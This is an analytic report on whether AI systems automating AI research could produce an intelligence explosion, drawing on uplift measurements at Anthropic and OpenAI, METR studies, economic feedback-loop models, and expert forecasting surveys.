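The rise is steep, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the tasks Claude leads would otherwise have taken 26% of the staff's time, and supervising them took no time, the staff could do about 1.35 times as much work as before (1 ÷ 0.74). If METR's estimate is roughly right, most of the gain must therefore come from AI's help with tasks that people still lead, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR. This calculation would be misleading if many of the tasks Claude leads are ones that nobody would have done before.

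### Measures inside OpenAI

Fortune noted that OpenAI based its September claim to have an "automated research intern" on its own metrics. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were then doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight hours of human labour. As recently as June, the agents had done less work than the people. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but OpenAI had more computing power by then, so the agents don't explain all of the increase.

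OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also gives a more useful measure, first published in September and updated in November. It estimates how long real assignments would have taken a person and how often agents completed them without help. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks.

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret, because OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. If researchers hand over more of the jobs agents do well, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. The rate will understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder jobs.

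The main ideas still came mostly from people. OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the key ideas behind two recent models, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

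OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents are as productive as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as productive per person. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

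These answers are more believable than a guess about productivity, because the question makes people think about what they would lose. But the choice was hypothetical, and nobody had to give up any colleagues. An extra colleague may also add less to a team than the average one does, in which case the true uplift is smaller than the answers imply.

### Why people misjudge their own gains

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that still makes researchers wary of such surveys. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but tasks had actually taken them 19% longer with it.

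The slowdown no longer applies, because coding agents have become much better since then. METR repeated the experiment in late 2025, and its estimates moved towards a speed-up. But by then some developers were reluctant to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the trial. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial missed much of the benefit. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because a fair comparison requires people to do long, tedious work they could have handed to an agent.

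Developers can misjudge how fast they work with AI. Someone who uses an agent may remember the minutes when it wrote code quickly and forget the time spent waiting for it and reading and correcting its code.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also used three differently worded questions to ask how AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI.

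METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data in an hour instead of a week. She builds it about 40 times as fast, but she gains only the value of a moderately useful dashboard, which she would never have spent a week building without AI.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. Only two had produced public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was not representative.

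Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. There is reason to be cautious about the first figure, because METR's trial at about that time found that AI made developers slower. The people in the survey did different kinds of work, so both results could be right, but respondents looking back from 2026 may also have struggled to remember how poor the earlier tools were.

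Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, employees using Mythos 5 had estimated about half that. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The rise between the polls is a little more informative than the figure of 12, since similar people presumably made similar mistakes both times.

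### Sixteen minutes

Naam thinks that OpenAI's success rates refute the more dramatic claims about AI research. He calculates that the agents' 80% time horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. From similar Google data, he gets about nine minutes. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give time horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

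Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this but says this difference in speed is too small to explain a 33-fold or 41-fold gap. The rest probably reflects the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and ordinary daily work. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, although a shift towards harder assignments could partly explain this.

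His figures are strong evidence that agents can't yet do most research unsupervised. They are weaker evidence against METR's estimate of the speed-up, because an unreliable agent can still save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing it successfully. She gives the task to the agent, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the work herself if the agent has failed. On average this takes her 20 + 90 = 110 minutes instead of 180, so she works about 1.6 times as fast.

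How much time a researcher saves depends on how quickly she can tell whether the agent has succeeded. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If checking the work takes 90 minutes instead of 20, the researcher saves no time.

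## Would the feedback loop accelerate or fade?

An agent that saves a researcher an hour a day gives her a one-time speedup. For AI progress to keep accelerating, laboratories have to use the time saved to build agents that save still more time, while the easy improvements run out. The loop accelerates if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder, and otherwise it fades. Economists have a simple model of these two effects, and most recent conclusions about an intelligence explosion come from putting numbers into it.

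### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether the feedback loop would accelerate. Yudkowsky thought that once an AI could redesign itself, each improvement would make the next one easier, and a single project might leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or even less. Hanson thought that useful intelligence consists of many separate pieces of knowledge and technique. Since many firms produce these pieces and copy or buy them from each other, he thought one team was unlikely to get very far ahead.

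In an article that year, Hanson extrapolated from the farming and industrial revolutions to a world economy with a doubling time of a week to a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one system or the whole economy would drive the acceleration.

A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, questioned whether self-improvement would accelerate. Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. The post compares designing machines to computer chess, where extra resources bring diminishing returns. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, its graph over time curves upward only slightly, and the machine keeps improving itself without an explosion.

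### The model

The model that economists now use has two main quantities. *A* is the level of software, measured by how much computing power it saves. If *A* doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power. *R* is research effort, which for now means mostly the work of human researchers. The growth rate of *A*, written *g*, is:

*g* = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they get in each other's way, for example by running the same experiment. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, the same team progresses half as fast each time the software doubles. The constant *k* sets the scale.

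While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation of AI R&D, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, so *A* can replace it in the formula, with a new value for *k*:

*g* = *k* · *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement in software raises the growth rate. Economists usually express this comparison as the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, fades if it is below 1, and continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1.

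Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year at the moment of full automation, which corresponds to a growth rate *g* of 1.1. In the model, *g* reaches ten times its starting value after 0.9 / ((λ−β) × 1.1) years. If λ−β is 0.5, that takes about 1.6 years, during which software becomes 100 times as efficient. About two months later the formula gives an infinite *A*, so the model must stop describing reality before that point.

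If λ−β is −0.3, the pace halves in 1 / (0.3 × 1.1), or about three years. Software still becomes about ten times as efficient in that time, compared with about 27 times at a constant pace. So even a fading loop can bring several years of rapid progress.

### What is *r*?

Researchers can estimate *r* from past data. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty. Then *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if both triple every year, *r* is 1. If software triples while effort doubles, *r* is about 1.6.

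*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the distinct authors who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three subfields. But the 90% intervals were very wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and the first two include values at which progress would fade.

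Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Chan and colleagues use these values in an example where software efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If efficiency instead started out tripling each year, the same tenfold speedup would take about 2.1 years.

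A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling research effort makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that doubling a workforce less than doubles its output. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, *r* would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. But historical data constrain *r*, the ratio of λ to β, better than they constrain either exponent, so a lower λ would probably come with a lower β. If λ is 1 and *r* stays at about 1.4, progress takes 2.9 years to become ten times as fast, instead of 2.1.

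Counting authors is also a poor way to measure research effort, because it gives a famous professor and a first-year student equal weight and misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. The choice of measure for software progress matters even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several published estimates. The last column of this table uses the paper's assumption that research effort triples every year.

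| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pre-training of leading models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, in an earlier study | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole training process | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole training process, in a 2026 study | 10 times | 2.1 |

The gap between small and leading models is a serious problem for the optimistic estimates. Some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help a lot only when a company trains with a great deal of computing power. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore depend on a growing stock of chips, and that part would disappear if the stock stayed fixed.

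Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which better algorithms improve a model only up to a limit set by its training compute. Beyond that limit, even brilliant new algorithms would not help without more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale, because they expected to have more chips every year. If the number of chips were fixed, companies would look for different methods and might find them.

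The estimates of *r* may also be too low. Most of them leave out improvements made after pre-training, including better tools for agents. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. Because the estimates could be too high or too low, the data are compatible with acceleration but don't establish it.

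### Do more agents produce more research?

After full automation, a company could have an enormous research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one benchmark, agents used around 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

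In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam doubts that so many agents would add much. The experiments he reviews suggest that larger teams of agents solve many problems faster but are only slightly better at harder ones. In some, the gains nearly stop. If each doubling of the workforce adds only a fixed amount to the pace of research, and each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress harder by a fixed percentage, the loop eventually fades.

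Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If tokens were the only cause, doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. But experiments also need chips and people to plan them, so these figures don't show what a fully automated workforce could do.

His evidence from teams of agents is more relevant, but it mostly concerns many agents working on one hard problem. AI research contains thousands of smaller questions that a million agents could work on separately, though they would still duplicate each other's work, and someone would have to combine the results. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* focuses on these problems and predicts that repetition and loss will grow as a company uses more agents. This is a good reason to doubt a λ of 1.4, but a λ below 1 would still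 allow acceleration if β were smaller.

### Experiments need chips

The strongest objection to a software-driven explosion is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a company replaced 2,000 researchers with 20 million AI systems and kept the same chips for experiments, each AI system would have one ten-thousandth as much computing power as each human had, and the company would have far more ideas than it could test.

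This could lower *r* a lot. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort and chips for the rest, which roughly matches researchers' share of the cost of training leading models. If only labour grows, an *r* of 1.4 falls to about 0.5, and progress fades.

Better software could solve the problem by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If that amount halves each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and *r* returns to 1.4. This works only if experiments remain informative when they use less computing power.

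Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace experimental compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. The answer depends on what counts as an experiment. A company with ten times as many chips as before can run ten times as many experiments if it can learn what it needs from experiments of the same size. But if its leading models have also grown tenfold and it has to test ideas near that scale, it can run no more experiments than before.

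Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the leading models, but that it remains possible if small experiments are enough. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Researchers already use small training runs to predict how larger ones will perform, and AI might improve these predictions. Some advances also need few experiments or none. But predictions from small runs can be wrong, and nobody has published enough data to show how often they are. Running AI agents also takes up chips that could be used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

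### Data

A company with better algorithms may also run out of useful training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Human experts can write examples for a model with less knowledge than they have, but they may struggle to help once its knowledge exceeds theirs.

In mathematics and code, synthetic data can fill much of the gap. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI system can write a large number of problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and train its successor on them. Simulated environments let a model practise in the same way. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing very fast.

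This is harder in subjects like biology, where a model may have to wait weeks for the result of an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could get much better at making training efficient while improving slowly at running a business or developing a drug.

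A shortage of data is therefore more likely to narrow an intelligence explosion than to prevent one. It could still slow the loop itself if better algorithms depend on better data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data. A company can't keep gaining indefinitely from filtering bad pages out of a dataset, but it can keep building new training environments, and AI can help. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many environments as exist now. Many of them would be useless unless AI also became good at judging which skills a model should practise.

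### Long training runs

Patel also estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because AI works about ten times as fast and doesn't stop at night or on weekends. But it would still have to wait months for a large training run to finish.

In Chan and colleagues' example, a year of progress at today's pace eventually takes five weeks. At that speed, the field would make about two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, during a three-month training run, so the model would be that far out of date when training ended. Companies would have to shorten their training runs or get most of their gains in other ways.

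AI developers can, to some extent, both shorten training runs and make their models better, since they can keep improving a finished model, and more efficient methods let them reach a given level of ability in less time. However, if they use an efficiency gain to shorten a run, they can't also use it to make the model better.

Ord thinks these delays are likely to change the shape of an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to first shorten each cycle of the loop, so the growth rate will rise. Eventually the cycle will get close to its minimum length. If each cycle still improves the software by the same percentage, growth will settle at a new, faster rate before slowing near some upper limit.

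The new rate depends on how long each cycle takes and how much it improves the software. If cycles shrink to a minimum of one month and each raises software efficiency by 10%, efficiency roughly triples every year, which is no faster than the starting pace in the earlier examples. If each cycle raises it by 50%, efficiency grows about 130-fold a year. Some cycles, such as an agent rewriting its own tools, take much less than a month, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

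### Tasks that resist automation

The model assumes that AI can do every research task. Suppose instead that AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, while people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would then take nine days of AI work and ten days of human work, for a total of 19 days, or 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would take ten days.

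Automating the last few tasks would speed up research greatly. If AI works 100 times as fast as people but does only 90% of the work, research is about nine times as fast. If it does 99% of the work, research is about 50 times as fast. Tom Davidson and three other economists found that if AI takes over tasks in both software and hardware research fast enough, it could in principle trigger explosive growth even while people still do some of the tasks. This result is theoretical, and nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or for how long.

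A similar limit applies to what the research improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training until the other parts limit further progress. For example, if a low-level routine already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Progress then slows unless AI also becomes good at improving something else. A company could therefore see several months of impressive acceleration without being close to an intelligence explosion.

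### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Most of these estimates describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop could already sustain its own acceleration, without any growth in chips or staff. From past models, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI capabilities. They also take *r* to be about 1, so the loop accelerates only if those 4.5 points are enough to roughly double research effort, which requires a rise of about 15% per point.

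To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period, while Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

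Even 9% is probably too high. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and making engineers more productive raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research also needs chips. If the real gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, as in METR's survey of technical workers, the figure drops to about 2% to 4% per point, which makes the loop roughly three to seven times too weak to accelerate.

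Naam reaches a similar conclusion. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, and he expects this would take major conceptual breakthroughs. But a calculation based on today's systems can't show what fully automated research would do. The research effort gained per point has probably been rising, and it would rise a lot if AI could do whole projects rather than parts of them.

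Chan and colleagues sound more worried, writing that gains from newer systems "are likely approaching that threshold". But they cite Cunningham and colleagues' paper for this, so the two verdicts are not independent. Both papers use much the same numbers, but Chan and colleagues put more emphasis on how fast the gap may be closing, while Cunningham and colleagues put more on the gap that remains.

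Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, had reached a similar view earlier with Daniel Eth. Their 2025 Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compares the rate of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, gives the software loop a better-than-even chance of accelerating after full automation. Naam's estimate doesn't directly contradict this, since it measures the loop while people still do much of the work. The disagreement is about how much stronger the loop would become without them.

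Other feedback loops could add to the software loop. Better AI can increase a company's revenue, which pays for more chips, and it can help design better chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of these loops add up. If the software loop had 60% of the strength needed to accelerate AI progress and the economic loops supplied another 50%, progress would accelerate, though neither would be enough alone. This would take longer than acceleration from software alone because it depends on new hardware.

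### What the November measurement changes

These calculations predate METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Eth and Davidson's report is from March 2025 and Ord's paper is from August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues published theirs on 15 September, and Naam made his calculation the same month. Chan and colleagues cite no evidence from after September.

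METR's finding matters most for the sceptics' case. According to Noahpinion, Naam originally argued, in part, that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. There is now a sign of it at Anthropic, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. The finding also supports Cunningham and colleagues' impression that the loop is getting stronger.

But a doubling of speed doesn't mean the loop can sustain itself. METR's figures imply that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If half of the earlier progress came from software and half from more computing power, and AI sped up only the software half, then software progress became about 2.4 times as fast. If research effort rose by the same factor while the models gained 16 points, it rose by between 5% and 6% per point. That is a little over a third of the rate needed for the loop to sustain itself, and it falls between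 Naam's estimate and Cunningham and colleagues'.

This rough calculation averages over a period in which AI's contribution was growing, so the newest models may add much more per point. The result also depends heavily on assuming an *r* of 1. If *r* were 2, the loop would need only about half as large an increase per point, and Anthropic would already be much closer to the threshold.

We can infer much less about *r* itself from the measurement, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing and people still led most of the research. Ord also warns that a few periods of rising growth aren't enough to predict its later course. If software improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would be accelerating, but it might still level off later.

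AI companies could find out more by giving some research teams extra AI labour and others extra computing power, and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest choosing the amounts at random, but acknowledge this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, a company that automated all of them would still have to wait for more chips.

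## What do surveys and forecasting panels expect?

Most groups of AI researchers and experienced forecasters expect human-level AI earlier than they did a few years ago, but their median dates still range from the 2040s to the end of the century. Changing the wording of a question can shift the answer by more than 50 years. Only a few surveys ask about recursive self-improvement itself.

### The AI Impacts surveys

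AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has put nearly the same questions to published AI researchers four times. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to consider when this becomes feasible, not when companies adopt it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

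In a 2016 survey, 352 researchers replied, about 21% of those invited, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received 738 responses that summer, a rate of about 17%, and the date was 2060. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers replied, about 15% of those invited, and the date fell to 2047. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, from December 2024. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, about 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Their date was 2042, which was 18 years away, compared with 45 years in the 2016 survey.

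The biggest drop came between 2022 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT in between is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, so the two groups of respondents weren't quite alike. The latest survey also drew on six venues, which makes the further five-year drop harder to attribute to changes in sampling. However, its respondents answered before agents could write code for hours without help, and AI Impacts didn't publish the results until 21 months later, in September 2026.

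The trend towards earlier dates is convincing only where researchers have repeated the same question. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a 2012–13 poll in which four groups of experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. The poll asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than AI Impacts' standard of doing every task better and more cheaply. The similarity between those dates and AI Impacts' 2042 therefore doesn't show that expert views stayed the same for 12 years.

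### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks some respondents about occupations instead of tasks, specifically when machines will be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2164 in the 2022 survey and by 2116 in the 2023 survey. By December 2024, the date was 2098. Like the date for tasks, it has moved closer, but it's still 56 years later.

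The two answers are inconsistent, because jobs are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps respondents accept "every task" easily because it is abstract, while a question about occupations makes them picture a surgeon or a judge and think of obstacles.

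The 2016 forecasts for when the AI researcher's own job would be automated, which ranged from 2096 to 2140, have the same problem. If we take them literally, machines would do every part of AI research better than people for at least 35 years before they could do the job. These dates are therefore poor evidence of when AI R&D will be fully automated.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of a median. Pooling the experts' answers about tasks and occupations gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is harder to quote than "2047", but it represents their answers much better.

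Their forecast was more accurate for a narrow task close to AI R&D. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system could download and fine-tune a language model without help. The agents in *PostTrainBench* were already doing a version of this in early 2026, though often not very well.

### Would an explosion follow?

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. The median chance of an explosive increase in the pace of technology worldwide within the same two years was 20%, and the middle half ran from 5% to 50%. Müller and Bostrom had also found a median of 10% for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and 75% within 30 years.

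AI Impacts has also asked survey respondents whether the argument for a feedback loop is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In 2023, just over half of those who answered thought the argument had at least an "about even chance" of being right.

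That sounds much more favourable than 10% or 20%, but the questions differ. This question allows five years rather than two, and it's easier to accept that a loop *could* have some effect than to predict that it will. The argument also starts from automated research, whereas the two-year questions start from AI that matches humans at every task, including physical ones. A laboratory might automate AI R&D long before robots can do every physical task, and much of the acceleration could then happen before the two-year period begins. A low answer to the two-year questions is therefore only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion.

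### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked all three groups about artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

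AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

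News reports tend to drop the "if". An 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, multiplied by a 50% chance that it then arrives by 2050, is only 40%. On these figures the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

The question also asks when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be later than AGI's arrival. Such wording is easy to misreport, as the institute itself once did. It had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and its experts' average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but a panelist could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the text after a blogger, titotal, pointed out the mistake, according to comments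 on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Experts also disagree more than the medians show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. Across all the panel's questions, differences between experts account for about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

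### The panel's record so far

The panel has been too cautious about near-term benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so one or two lucky solutions would change the score a lot. In earlier work, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on other benchmarks.

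In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The median expert gave an even chance that the same measure would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The measure was at about three hours when the survey closed, so reaching eight would take fewer than one and a half doublings, or about six months at the recent rate of one doubling every four months or so. The experts may have expected progress to slow, but they had also underestimated progress on the programming benchmark.

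A forecast of 2050 for AGI could still be right, because benchmarks favour tasks that a program can check, while the institute's definition covers every desk job. Someone could expect AI to master programming tests quickly but take decades to match an excellent social worker or diplomat. Still, people who keep underestimating short-run progress have probably given too little weight to early dates.

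The panel now expects AI to have a slightly larger impact than it did in 2025. The institute asked its panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

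### Twenty-five researchers in conversation

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers directly about AI self-improvement in August and September 2025, though the interviews can't give a reliable median. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two of the researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

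Sixteen people expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often because of limits on computing power or data. At least 11 of the 20 must have been among them. Their concern is consistent with these doubts, because most of them worried that automated research would speed up every other risk from AI, which could happen without explosive growth.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another prove false. They also discussed self-improvement regularly at work, with their bosses' encouragement, whereas one PhD student said an academic who raised it risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

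Company researchers and academics both have reasons to lean the way they do. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and companies need to impress investors. Academics get credit for criticism and see less of the newest systems. The company researchers probably had better evidence about how fast the tools were improving, so their near-term expectations deserve more weight. That evidence is much less helpful for judging whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation, which nobody has seen. The sample is also tiny, with seven current company researchers and nine academics, and Field and colleagues used Claude to help classify their positions.

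The researchers also named milestones that would change their minds, and some have since come closer. One company scientist was watching for a 40-hour time horizon, which he or she thought might take another five doublings. By May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, fewer than two doublings short of that mark. A researcher at a non-profit wanted to see AI train a seven-billion-parameter model almost entirely on its own. Agents can now turn a base model into an assistant, but that leaves out pre-training, the most expensive part. Other milestones still look distant, such as making AI researchers ten times as productive, or proposing the next major training method and showing that it works at scale.

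### A poll on self-improvement

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online about recursive self-improvement, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined the term as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. About 26% said this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen.

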